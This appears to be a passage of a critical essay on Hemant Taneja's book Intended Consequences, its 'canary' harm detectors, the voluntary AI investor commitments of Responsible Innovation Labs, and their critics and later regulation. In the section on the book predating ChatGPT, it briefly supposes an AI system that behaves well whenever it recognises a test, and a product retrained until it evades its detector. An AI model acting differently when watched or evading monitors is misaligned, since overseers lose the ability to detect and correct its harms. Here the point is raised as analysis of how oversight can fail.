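Even for a known harm, a 92% score means much less when the harm is rare. Suppose a platform carries a million articles a day, 1% of them machine-written fakes, and the canary is right 92% of the time on both fakes and genuine articles. It would flag 9,200 of the 10,000 fakes, but also 79,200 of the 990,000 genuine articles, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. In the Grover test, where half the articles were machine-written, the same error rates would make 92% of alarms correct.

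In general, if *r* is the share of cases that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful cases that the canary flags and *f* the share of harmless cases that it flags, the proportion of correct alarms is

*sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, *f* would have to fall from 8% to about 0.9%. Even 1% may be too high for *r*. Before the 2024 US election, Government Technology reported that AI-made media accounted for about 1% of the posts that X users had flagged as misleading, so the share among all posts was presumably far lower.

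Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends two minutes on each, the platform needs about 370 full-time reviewers, which Meta could afford and a startup could not. If the software blocks articles automatically, it removes 79,200 genuine ones every day. Zellers and colleagues wanted humans to stay involved for this reason. But review takes time, and a false rumour can do its damage within hours, as in Villasenor's example of an election-day claim that polling stations have closed.

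Checking every flagged article with a second detector of the same accuracy would raise the share of correct alarms to 57%, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. The platform would then miss 1,536 fakes instead of 800. In practice, detectors trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

False alarms also make the canary's output a poor key consequence indicator. If the number of fakes in the example halves, total alarms fall by only about 5%, because most of them are false. If engineers adjust the canary to flag 7% of genuine articles instead of 8%, alarms fall by about 11%, even if it catches as many fakes as before. A manager with a target for fewer alarms could therefore meet it more easily by adjusting the canary than by reducing the harm. The company should instead have people regularly check a random sample and report the estimated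 harm.

### Who hears the alarm

In Taneja's design, the canary warns the company that profits from the product. According to the documents that Haugen released, Facebook's staff had already tracked the harms without a canary and warned their managers, who ignored them. Better detection would not have changed this. Companies also tend to overrate their own efforts. Taneja cites a 2021 Boston Consulting Group report in which more than half of enterprises overestimated their progress on responsible AI and only 12% had fully implemented a programme.

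His article with Nohria goes further than the book excerpt by suggesting that regulators might assess new technologies before launch, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs, but with less delay. If a regulator received a canary's results directly, managers would have a reason to act on them. They would also have a reason to build a less sensitive canary, so the regulator would have to test the software too.

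### Explanations and personal data

Taneja makes three other demands in the 2019 article. The first is that founders should be able to explain in fairly simple terms why their algorithms tend to reach their conclusions. Taneja asks whether readers would trust an unexplained AI with a medical diagnosis or a criminal sentence, and predicts that companies with "black-box AI" will eventually lose users and the cooperation of regulators. Taneja (2021) calls for accountable, transparent and explainable AI in *The Promises and Perils of AI*.

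A system can be a black box because its maker keeps it secret or because it is too complicated to explain, and the remedies differ. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), before Taneja's book, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score whose maker would not reveal the formula, as long as they also received warnings about its limits. Publishing the formula would end that secrecy, but publishing a large language model's billions of numbers explains very little, and its makers usually can't explain simply and accurately why it produced a particular answer. A great many people use such models anyway, which so far counts against Taneja's prediction.

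A founder's simple explanation may also be wrong. For a diagnosis, a trial showing how often the system is right is better evidence than a clear explanation of how it works. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations without understanding them. The demand for an explanation is much stronger for a prison sentence, because a defendant needs to know the reasons to dispute them.

Taneja's second demand is that companies be open about how they collect and use personal data. He thinks this is inevitable even if governments do nothing. But openness doesn't limit what data a company collects. A company that describes its tracking in a long privacy policy may be open about it and still intrusive. Canaries make this problem worse because they need personal data to detect harms. To check for racial discrimination, a company has to know or guess its users' race, and to detect social isolation, it has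 to study whom they talk to. The excerpt lists privacy intrusions among the harms canaries should catch but doesn't discuss how much personal data the canaries would need.

The third demand concerns companies whose data shuts out rivals. A small shop that sells through Amazon gives Amazon sales data that helps it compete with the shop. Taneja wants such "data monopolies" to price fairly and support other innovators, and warns that they otherwise face restrictive regulation. By the book's own standard, this is mostly mindset without mechanism, because the data advantage is profitable and Taneja offers no business model that would reward giving it up. Canaries could even increase this advantage. Taneja notes that Google leads in translation because it sees so many searches, emails and documents, and the same data would help it build better canaries than a startup could.

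### A book from before ChatGPT

The book came out ten months before ChatGPT, and its published passages on AI are mainly about bias, misinformation and privacy. Taneja also mentions more dangerous failures in AI that guides healthcare, operates a dam or helps weapons identify targets, but he treats them as glitches. In these passages, AI causes harm because its makers overlooked something, outsiders hijacked it or the business model rewards the harm. He also wants canaries to check that a company's AI is "tracking with the company's intentions". Such checks could cover an AI system that works against its makers' aims, but the published passages do not discuss one.

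Such a system would be harder to check than a camera that follows a bald head whether or not anyone is testing it. If the system behaved well whenever it recognised a test, the test results would contain no examples of the harm for engineers to train a canary on.

A canary can also stop working because of how engineers use it. Brookings' *Fighting deepfakes when detection fails* describes how researchers learned to recognise fake videos by their unnatural blinking, and how new fakes blinked properly within months. It adds that people who make fakes can use a detector directly to improve their work. A company could accidentally train its product to evade the canary if its engineers kept retraining it until the alarms stopped, since they might remove only the signs the canary detects. The company would need at least one other test that the engineers never train against.

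## How the book was received and what its critics dispute

The publisher describes *Intended Consequences* as a Wall Street Journal bestseller, so it sold well at least briefly. It seems to have attracted very few independent reviews. By January 2026, its Goodreads page had two reader reviews and 30 ratings, averaging just under four stars out of five.

Students at Stanford heard the ideas in 2021, before the book came out, from people promoting them, including Taneja and Jon Zieger. In Stanford eCorner's *Toward a Future of Responsible Innovation* (2021), Zieger argued that investors could change the industry by making ethical standards a condition of investment. Most of the public criticism came later and was about the programme Taneja built around the book.

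### A nonprofit and five commitments

Taneja set up Responsible Innovation Labs in 2021 with two former Stripe executives. Zieger, previously Stripe's general counsel, was its first executive director. General Catalyst promised the nonprofit all proceeds from the book. Responsible Innovation Labs (2022) announced a charter and new members in June 2022, including some institutions that invest in venture funds. It was a small operation. Impala's summary of its tax filing, *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*, lists nearly 100 member firms and advisers and about $497,000 for its programme in 2022.

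On 14 November 2023, the group published five voluntary commitments on AI at an event in San Francisco with Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary. About 35 investors signed at the start. The commitments are to:

1. win support for responsible AI across the organisation and set up internal governance
2. be suitably open about AI systems and document them
3. forecast risks and benefits
4. audit and test products for safety
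5. keep collecting feedback and making improvements

A longer guide explains how to carry them out. According to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023), it includes advice on consulting people outside the company, which Taneja's framework had largely neglected.

Investors promised less than the list suggests. They agreed to "make reasonable efforts" to encourage their startups to adopt the commitments, to consult the commitments before investing and to foster responsible practices, according to the text quoted in Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023). An investor could raise the subject once, get a poor answer, fund the startup anyway and still claim to have kept the promise. Six weeks earlier, *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* (Confino, 2023) had described a tougher plan, in which signatories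 would disclose safety evaluations and submit to regular audits.

The AI safety principles also had "no clear enforcement mechanism", according to Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing*. Gaurab Bansal, who by then ran the Labs, hoped that founders and investors would hold each other to their word. But founders who need money are unlikely to denounce an investor, and investors lose by exposing a startup they partly own. Bansal told Axios that the aim was "trying to bring about a mindset of responsibility", which is only half of what the book itself says a framework needs.

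Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, counted more than 100 signatories to the pledge by February 2024. It told startups to expect requests for risk forecasts, testing plans and evidence of governance. If investors do ask for these, the pledge has some effect even without enforcement, but nobody seems to have published a check on whether they do. Responsible Innovation Labs has also become much quieter. The events and resources pages of its newsletter have only four posts from after 2023, the latest apparently from August 2025.

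### "Absolutely not"

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, reposted the announcement of the commitments with the words "Absolutely not". He had set out his reasons a month earlier in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which argues that slowing AI leads to preventable deaths. If an AI tool would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a longer review that delayed it by six months would result in about 500 deaths, which in Taneja's terms are an unintended consequence of caution. Nobody could identify these people, but the victims of a faulty product can sue and talk to reporters, so a founder who is afraid of scandal will worry about those victims and overlook the people harmed by delay.

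This is a serious argument, and Taneja's framework has no indicator for the harm caused by delay. But the argument holds only if the tool works, and no one can know that without testing it. Livongo's trial showed how easily a company can overestimate its own product.

Other critics thought the pledge would help large companies. A compliance officer who costs $200,000 a year takes up a tenth of a startup's $2 million budget, but only one part in 500,000 of a large company's $100 billion budget. Uniform rules can therefore protect the biggest firms from competition. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, later called bad government policy the number one threat to startups.

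Responsible Innovation Labs said it had written standards for startups partly to prevent this. One of its advisers told Confino that large companies already had staff with doctorates working on AI safety and startups did not. But the critics had some reason to see a voluntary pledge as a precursor to regulation, because an early outline of the project from the Labs lists "recommendations for industry regulation" among its intended products.

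The third objection concerned open-source AI. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall it or see what people do with it. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group Fast.AI, wrote in a post that it is "literally impossible" to ensure the safety of a general-purpose model, and that trying is likely to make things less safe. He is right that nobody can "ensure" safety, the word used in the fourth commitment, because nobody can test every use of such a model. But a developer can still test for particular dangers and publish the results. Howard's claim that trying is likely to reduce safety needs more argument than he gave.

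PYMNTS reported that some people in AI cancelled meetings with investors over the pledge, and that one chief executive welcomed the list of signatories because it showed which investors to turn down. Others doubted that venture capitalists were competent to audit an AI model.

Taneja replied the next day. He said that open source was important and that the best technology must not fall into "anti-democratic hands", and he promised to help founders of small companies get a hearing in Washington. He also wanted to avoid bad regulation, "like some EU proposals", and distinguished a company's internal governance from regulation by the state. This distinction doesn't answer Howard, but it is Taneja's best answer to Andreessen, since a startup that disliked the pledge could take money from another investor.

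The two camps are closer than their quarrel suggested. A partner at Lux Capital, one of the signatories, told Axios that his firm wanted people to feel comfortable with AI so that they would adopt it widely. Andreessen also wants wide adoption. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* pointed out that venture capitalists on both sides are also advertising their firms to founders.

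### Amnesty's scorecard

Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre criticised investors from the other direction in December 2023. They examined whether the ten largest venture funds with investments in generative AI, and two startup accelerators (which give very young companies money and training), carried out human rights due diligence. This means looking for ways an investment could violate people's rights, preventing or reducing the harm, and accounting for it publicly.

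The researchers read the firms' public documents and asked two questions under each of four headings. On each question, they gave two points for something already in place and one for something in progress, so a firm could score up to 16. Nine of the twelve firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, scored zero.

| Firm | Commitment | Policy | Due diligence | Help for startups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
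| Techstars | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Insight Partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| General Catalyst | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Nine others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nine firms that scored zero held 88 of the 109 generative AI investments in the survey, although two firms may have backed the same startup. General Catalyst scored higher, but it earned half of its points for stating a commitment and the rest for work in progress. Its point for policy appears to come from signing a pledge that Taneja's nonprofit had issued a few weeks earlier. Bessemer Venture Partners scored zero, although Impala names it among the investors who had joined the Labs.

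A zero means only that the researchers found no evidence. Some firms may do this work without publishing it, and others may cover it in a general risk policy. The researchers wrote to all twelve in May 2023 and again in November, and none answered. Amnesty International's press release, *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty*, says that leading firms "have refused" to carry out due diligence, but their silence does not prove a refusal. Still, General Catalyst's silence is hard to excuse, because its chief executive was asking startups to be open about their risks that autumn.

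Amnesty also disagrees with Taneja about why a company should behave well. Under the UN principles that Amnesty applies, a company has to respect human rights whether or not doing so is profitable, and an investor who can't get a startup to stop serious abuse should consider selling its shares. Taneja tries to design companies so that profit and human rights don't conflict. His approach is probably more persuasive to founders, but it offers less to people whose rights a company would find expensive to respect.

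### The fund has a mechanism too

Catherine Bracy, who founded the campaign group TechEquity, argues in her book *World Eaters* (2025) that venture capital, Taneja's own field, drives much of the harm. She told Hendrix (2025), in *How Venture Capital Warps the World*, "it's not the technology. It's the capital."

She starts with the power law, venture funds' dependence on a few giant successes. Early venture capitalists backed risky inventions and found that their returns followed this pattern. Later ones, she says, aimed for it and pushed every company to grow as if it might become one of the giants.

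For example, suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and hopes to triple its $100 million. One of the companies can grow steadily and turn the fund's $5 million into $15 million. Or it can expand recklessly, with a 5% chance of returning $500 million and a 95% chance of returning nothing. The gamble is worth $25 million on average, so the fund prefers it. The founder, who has only one company, would probably choose the steady path. If the gamble also does an average of $20 million of harm to the public, the steady path would be better for society, but the fund still prefers the gamble because it doesn't pay for that harm.

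Bracy in effect applies Taneja's point about money and good intentions to the investor. A founder may have a virtuous business model, but the business model of the fund on the board rewards reckless growth. Taneja's plan to hold shares for longer helps with harms that emerge slowly, but it doesn't address the preference for long shots, since a patient fund can be just as eager as an impatient one to seek a giant company.

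Bracy's alternative is a fund that can profit from ordinary good businesses. Her example is Indie VC, run by Bryce Roberts, which gives companies time to find out how large they can naturally become. She wants governments to create incentives for more such funds. She acknowledges that neither founders nor investors know at the start which companies could become giants. Some products also need far more money before they earn anything than a fund like Roberts's could supply. Her criticism is therefore strongest for businesses such as local media and housing, and weaker for companies like Stripe, which she accepts as a natural fit for venture capital.

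### Should investors decide which products exist?

Taneja wants investors to turn down products that are likely to do harm, while Andreessen's side would rather let customers and the law decide. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) gives examples of what an investor may end up funding. Johnston's group, The Midas Project, surveyed 18 of the firm's investments, including a company that runs fake social media accounts that pass off AI-made advertisements as posts by real people, another that wants to make cheating with AI normal in job interviews and tests, and a platform that hosts thousands of deepfake models, 96% of them aimed at identifiable women.

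Johnston is a campaigner and chose the firm's "most notorious" investments, so the list is weak evidence about the rest of its portfolio. But it weakens the idea that an investor can stay neutral. Every venture firm rejects most of the startups that approach it, so it is already choosing which products get a chance, and ignoring the people a product is likely to harm is part of that choice.

Products that depend on deceiving people are fairly easy to judge. Legal products that many adults want, such as gambling apps or AI companions, are harder. Investors are a small, wealthy and unelected group, and Taneja's own record with Snap and Robinhood shows how unreliable their foresight is. A founder with an unpopular but useful idea could reasonably worry if every investor consulted the same list of harms.

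One investor's refusal rarely achieves much. Suppose 20 firms could fund a startup and each has a 90% chance of turning it down on principle. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, so the startup has an 88% chance of finding money. To keep a product off the market, nearly all investors would have to refuse together. Taneja therefore needs a coalition, but investors with that much combined power alarm his opponents. A law against the product would be more effective, and voters could remove the people who wrote it.

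### Promises and laws

In his 2021 open letter, Taneja complained that regulators lack "access to the underlying information", but a law can force companies to hand it over. By 2023 he was working with the Commerce Department and urging other investors not to treat Washington as an enemy, though he still warned against rules that would slow companies down.

Several governments have since regulated AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

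The New York duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California limits its heaviest duties to companies of the same size. This partly addresses Andreessen's worry about small firms. But a ten-person startup with a harmful product falls outside both laws, so Taneja's commitments could matter there.

The European Union's AI Act covers smaller companies, since it regulates systems partly by how people use them, but it has been slow to take effect. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, and a later amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In that time, a startup could launch, reach millions of users and fail. In the United States, President Biden issued an executive order on AI two weeks before Taneja's commitments,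 and President Trump later overturned it, as AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026) notes. Taneja was right that investors can act sooner than governments, and private commitments can also remain in place when the president changes.

It is unclear whether investors keep such promises. The most encouraging evidence comes from Europe, where companies could join a voluntary pact to prepare early for the AI Act. All the companies that joined began work on the three required commitments, which covered governance, identifying high-risk systems and staff training, and more than half went further, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers achievements*. However, the Commission was reporting on a pact it ran itself, and starting work is a low standard. The companies also knew that a binding law was coming, so preparing early was in their interest, while the signatories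 of Taneja's pledge had no such deadline.

Voluntary programmes can also affect the law that follows. The Commission says that feedback from the pact helped shape its proposal to simplify the AI Act, the amendment that brought the delay. That feedback may have removed some impractical rules, but it also gave the companies a say in how soon the law would bind them. Andreessen Horowitz has sought influence more directly. Johnston reports that it helped launch a $100 million political fund. Investors on both sides evidently expect the law to matter more than voluntary pledges.

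### From responsibility to resilience

Taneja still describes himself as an advocate of responsible innovation in his Goodreads profile, but only well down the page. The profile opens with his vision of General Catalyst as an "investment and transformation company" that supports "global resilience through applied AI". He wants to invest in the systems that democracies and their allies depend on, and his list of investments includes the defence company Anduril. He had already raised the theme of democracy in his 2023 reply to critics, where he warned about anti-democratic hands.

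In *Anthropic and General Catalyst* (October 2026), Taneja and Sternfels argued that markets undervalue companies that can absorb shocks, because investors see the cost of spare capacity immediately but its value only when something goes wrong. Their examples include the chipmaker TSMC, which pays more to build factories outside Taiwan, and the oil company Aramco, whose extra pipelines helped it keep supplying customers during the Iran war.

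The argument for resilience resembles the one in *Intended Consequences*. In both, a company invests early in a quality that the market will reward later, and Taneja picks examples that have already succeeded. But resilience mainly benefits the company that has it. Aramco's pipelines protect its customers from a shortage but do nothing for the climate, whereas the publisher of *Intended Consequences* gave customers' energy use as its first example of a consequence worth measuring.

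Taneja and Sternfels keep the older concern in one passage of the article, where they write that a company can look resilient while "consuming resilience from the system around it". Their example is AI data centres that use up an electricity grid's spare capacity. They say the most resilient companies will invest in the systems they depend on, but they don't explain what would make a company do so when its competitors can use the same grid without paying for the improvement.

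Their opening example is Amazon, which in 1999 built far more warehouse space than it needed and later opened the extra space to independent sellers. In 2019, Taneja had called Amazon a monopoly and complained about the data it collected from those sellers.
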